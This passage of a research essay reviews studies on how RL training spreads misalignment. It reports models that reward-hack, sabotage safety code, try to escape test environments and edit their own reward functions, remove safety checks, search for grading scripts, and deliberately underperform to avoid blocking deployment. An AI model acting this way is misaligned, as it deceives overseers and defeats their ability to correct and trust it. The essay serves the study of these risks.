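### Rewarding bad advice

Wang and colleagues then produced the same effect by RL. They trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, by having another model give high scores to its inaccurate answers. Although o3-mini was never shown a bad answer to copy, it became more misaligned on the unrelated questions as training went on. It also became less coherent, so they measured each model at the last point where no more than 5% of its answers were incoherent.

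A version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. This difference did not appear in the supervised experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL, where the model learns from its own answers.

They also point out that a score carries much less information than a written answer, and infer that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This is consistent with the earlier argument that choosing a goal may take only a few bits.

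No developer would deliberately reward wrong medical advice, so the more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. Anthropic has tested its effects.

### Cheating in Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used coding tasks from the company's real RL training, chosen because a model could pass their tests by cheating. The researchers first taught a pretrained model about the cheats, either through documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with RL, and it learned to cheat, as they expected.

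The model also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When used as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting each reduced the spread of misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting uses training prompts that permit the cheating. With these prompts, the model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

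The researchers taught the model about the cheats in advance. A model without that knowledge might find them late, rarely or never. The study therefore shows what can happen once a model cheats a lot, but not how often ordinary RL would lead a model to cheat that much.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compares separate RL runs. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that never had. All of these models had undergone RL, so the amount of RL can't be the whole explanation. What the training rewarded and how the prompt presented it made a large difference.

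OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues tested an o3-mini model that had learned during RL to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their 44 questions, but it had changed in two ways that a test for malice alone would have missed. It was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

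### Anthropic's 2026 experiment

Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the incidents partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had also trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which it had found reward hacking or thought it was possible. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the model then tried in simulations to escape its test environment, attack outside systems and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously.

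The misbehaviour had limits. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, was no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused when someone urged it to escape onto the internet. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

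This result partly supports Toby Ord's hypothesis that RL teaches narrow things, since the cheating did not turn into general malice. But cheating whenever there is a grader is still much broader than any of the 80 environments. It is also close to the disposition Cotra feared, doing whatever scores best. An agent that treats its work as a graded task could therefore cheat often.

Ordinary training also includes some such environments. ITmedia reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month in April 2026 to review them, and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10%. Two months earlier, it had undone three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. Training a model only on the worst environments is an extreme case, but it differs from ordinary training in degree.

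### Evaluation awareness in o3

A model that plays what Cotra calls the training game has to work out what its graders want. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found in September 2025 that o3 reasoned this way more often over a part of its RL training that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

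OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the same run. The run included no alignment tests, so the model didn't pick up the habit by practising on them. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, but on both kinds of test the model reasoned more often about how someone might score or monitor it. In one environment this reasoning became steadily more common while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning can't be the full explanation.

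In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that the late version of the model regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. He also reports an experiment in which the model took more covert actions when researchers removed reasoning about being evaluated from its chain of thought, and fewer when they inserted it.

In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions became more common during the run or stayed at roughly the same high rate. However, OpenAI found no sign of a villainous character and no misaligned behaviour on some of the tests from Anthropic's November study. This may be because successful reward hacking had been rare in this run.

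The result shows that RL aimed at capabilities can change what a model attends to without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence on premise 2, because OpenAI has not said how much compute the run used. Hobbhahn mentions a more relevant case, a very small run meant to make a model safer. Evaluation awareness rose even though the researchers had removed every example that mentioned evaluation.

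A newer model can mention being tested less often than its predecessor. Forkast reports that Apollo found evaluation awareness in 43% of samples from a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 and 16% from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model can change its behaviour in response to a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning models on documents about how evaluations are designed made them score as safer, although their reasoning didn't mention evaluation.

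### Following one model through its training

Outsiders can't repeat these measurements on o3, but the developers of the open model OLMo 3 released copies from every stage of its training. These stages included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The last stage was RL with verifiable rewards.

In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) ran 444 prompts from safety tests on versions of the 32-billion-parameter model from different stages of training. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned that it might be in a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, DPO cut it sharply, and RL raised it again, by about half on average from the first RL checkpoint to the last.

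During supervised fine-tuning, OLMo learned to mention possible tests by copying example answers written by DeepSeek-R1, 21% of which mentioned one in the sample that Bharadwaj and Kirk checked. RL also raised the rate, although it gave OLMo no such answers to copy. OLMo 3.1, which differs from OLMo 3 only in having had about three more weeks of RL, mentioned tests nearly twice as often. Bharadwaj and Kirk could not find out why RL had this effect, because the developers did not release the model's attempts from RL training.

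The pattern was different for power-seeking. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and similar conduct. Another model judged whether each answer contained such reasoning.

| Stage of training | Answers with power-seeking reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
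|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| End of RL | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that RL does not steadily make a model more power-seeking. The rate fell sharply over the later steps, and a 32-billion-parameter version also ended RL with a lower rate than it had after supervised fine-tuning. Most of the early rise came during DPO, before RL began. The count then went from 29 answers at the end of DPO to 35 at step 200 of RL, a difference that could easily be chance.

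This counts against a simple forecast that more RL means more power-seeking. But it doesn't support premise 2, because RL changed the model's answers a great deal, in the direction its developers would want. The rate fell during RL to less than a third of its starting value.

There are reasons for caution about the fall itself. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, though on 88% at the end of RL. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, so if the model's reasoning grew longer during RL, fewer of the judged answers might have been complete.

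Evaluation awareness could also be part of the explanation. It fell during DPO and rose during RL in the larger OLMo, while power-seeking rose during DPO and then fell over most of RL in the smaller one. We would expect this pattern if the models gave safer answers when they recognised a test, but nobody has yet measured evaluation awareness and power-seeking on the same model and prompts.

### Characters learned in pretraining

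*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, offers an explanation for why fine-tuning on insecure code should lead a model to give bad advice about medicines. It builds on the idea that a base model simulates many characters. On this account, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

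On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's programs is probably malicious or careless, so the model learns to predict that the Assistant will be malicious or careless in other situations too. If the user asked for the flaws, the same code suggests only that the Assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare adding such a request to the training prompts, known as inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to be a bully.

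On this account, so little compute is enough because pretraining has already supplied the character. Studies of models' internal activity give the account some support. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features with recognisable meanings. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

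In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before training it on insecure code. When he blocked this structure throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.0% instead of 27.7%, while blocking a random structure of the same size changed nothing. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. The model had also already been trained as an assistant, so the structure may not have come from pretraining.

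Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of emergent misalignment by searching a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activated the relevant persona features. They repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the view that the features came from such stories, although a feature can respond to a kind of text without having come from it.

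If Marks and colleagues are right, Byrnes was correct that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others, but premise 2 is still false, because selecting a different character can change behaviour in every situation that the character would handle differently. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so it should be easier to recognise. That is reassuring about detection, but the behaviour could still be very harmful, as it has been in people with those traits.

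*Shallow Beliefs* fine-tuned a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. Afterwards, the model expressed this belief much more often, even when someone argued against it. If persona selection is right, the belief should have made cheating poor evidence of a bad character, and so kept misalignment from spreading. The fine-tuning didn't prevent the spread, although a statement in the prompt did. Perhaps the belief was too superficial, as the paper's title suggests.

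### Whether stronger RL leaves the human range

The essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that persona selection may describe weak RL but "completely breaks" under strong RL. RL rewards whatever works, whether or not any person or character would do it. The essay cites as evidence that chains of thought can become harder to read under heavy RL, the same sign that Byrnes looked for.

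A comment on *the persona selection model* links this to the share of compute. In the scenario *AI 2027*, training for agency starts to significantly affect a model's aims as it comes to use more compute than pretraining. On this view, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute matters, but a low ratio only makes a model's faults more likely to be the kind humans have.

Marks and colleagues accept part of this. RL has trained networks from scratch to play superhuman chess and Go, and those networks contained no human characters to select. They expect that greatly scaling up later training would give a model more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any character. But they had not found their account any worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up this training substantially.

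The o3 run is some evidence for the rival view. The model came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and OpenAI found no misaligned character behind its misaligned actions. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about graders may be generally useful for getting high rewards, so large RL runs would tend to produce it in any sufficiently capable model. But human students also think about what an examiner wants, so even this reasoning isn't clearly outside the human range.

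These experiments show that small runs can change dispositions broadly, but none shows that RL has given a model a lasting goal of its own. Most measure answers to single questions or behaviour within one task, so someone could still argue that a goal lasting for weeks needs far more training.

### Reversing the change

A small fine-tuning run can remove emergent misalignment as well as cause it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. When they instead used good health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, the score fell to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

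This is further evidence against premise 2, since an even smaller run changed the model's behaviour broadly again. It also suggests that the order of training matters. A developer could use a small amount of compute at the end of training to correct a bad disposition or spoil a good one.

The repair was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the advice may have suppressed the broader misbehaviour without removing its source.

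Training meant to fix misalignment can also hide it. In Anthropic's November study, safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more generally that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment in place, and that it can reappear when something in the context triggers it.

OpenAI saw misaligned behaviour fall in one test and rise in another between the end of the o3 run and the released model. In the first, where the model could falsify safety records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In the second, where a high score would block the model's deployment, deliberate underperformance and similar misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about graders rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Even in the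 first test, OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about its graders or only stopped writing about them.
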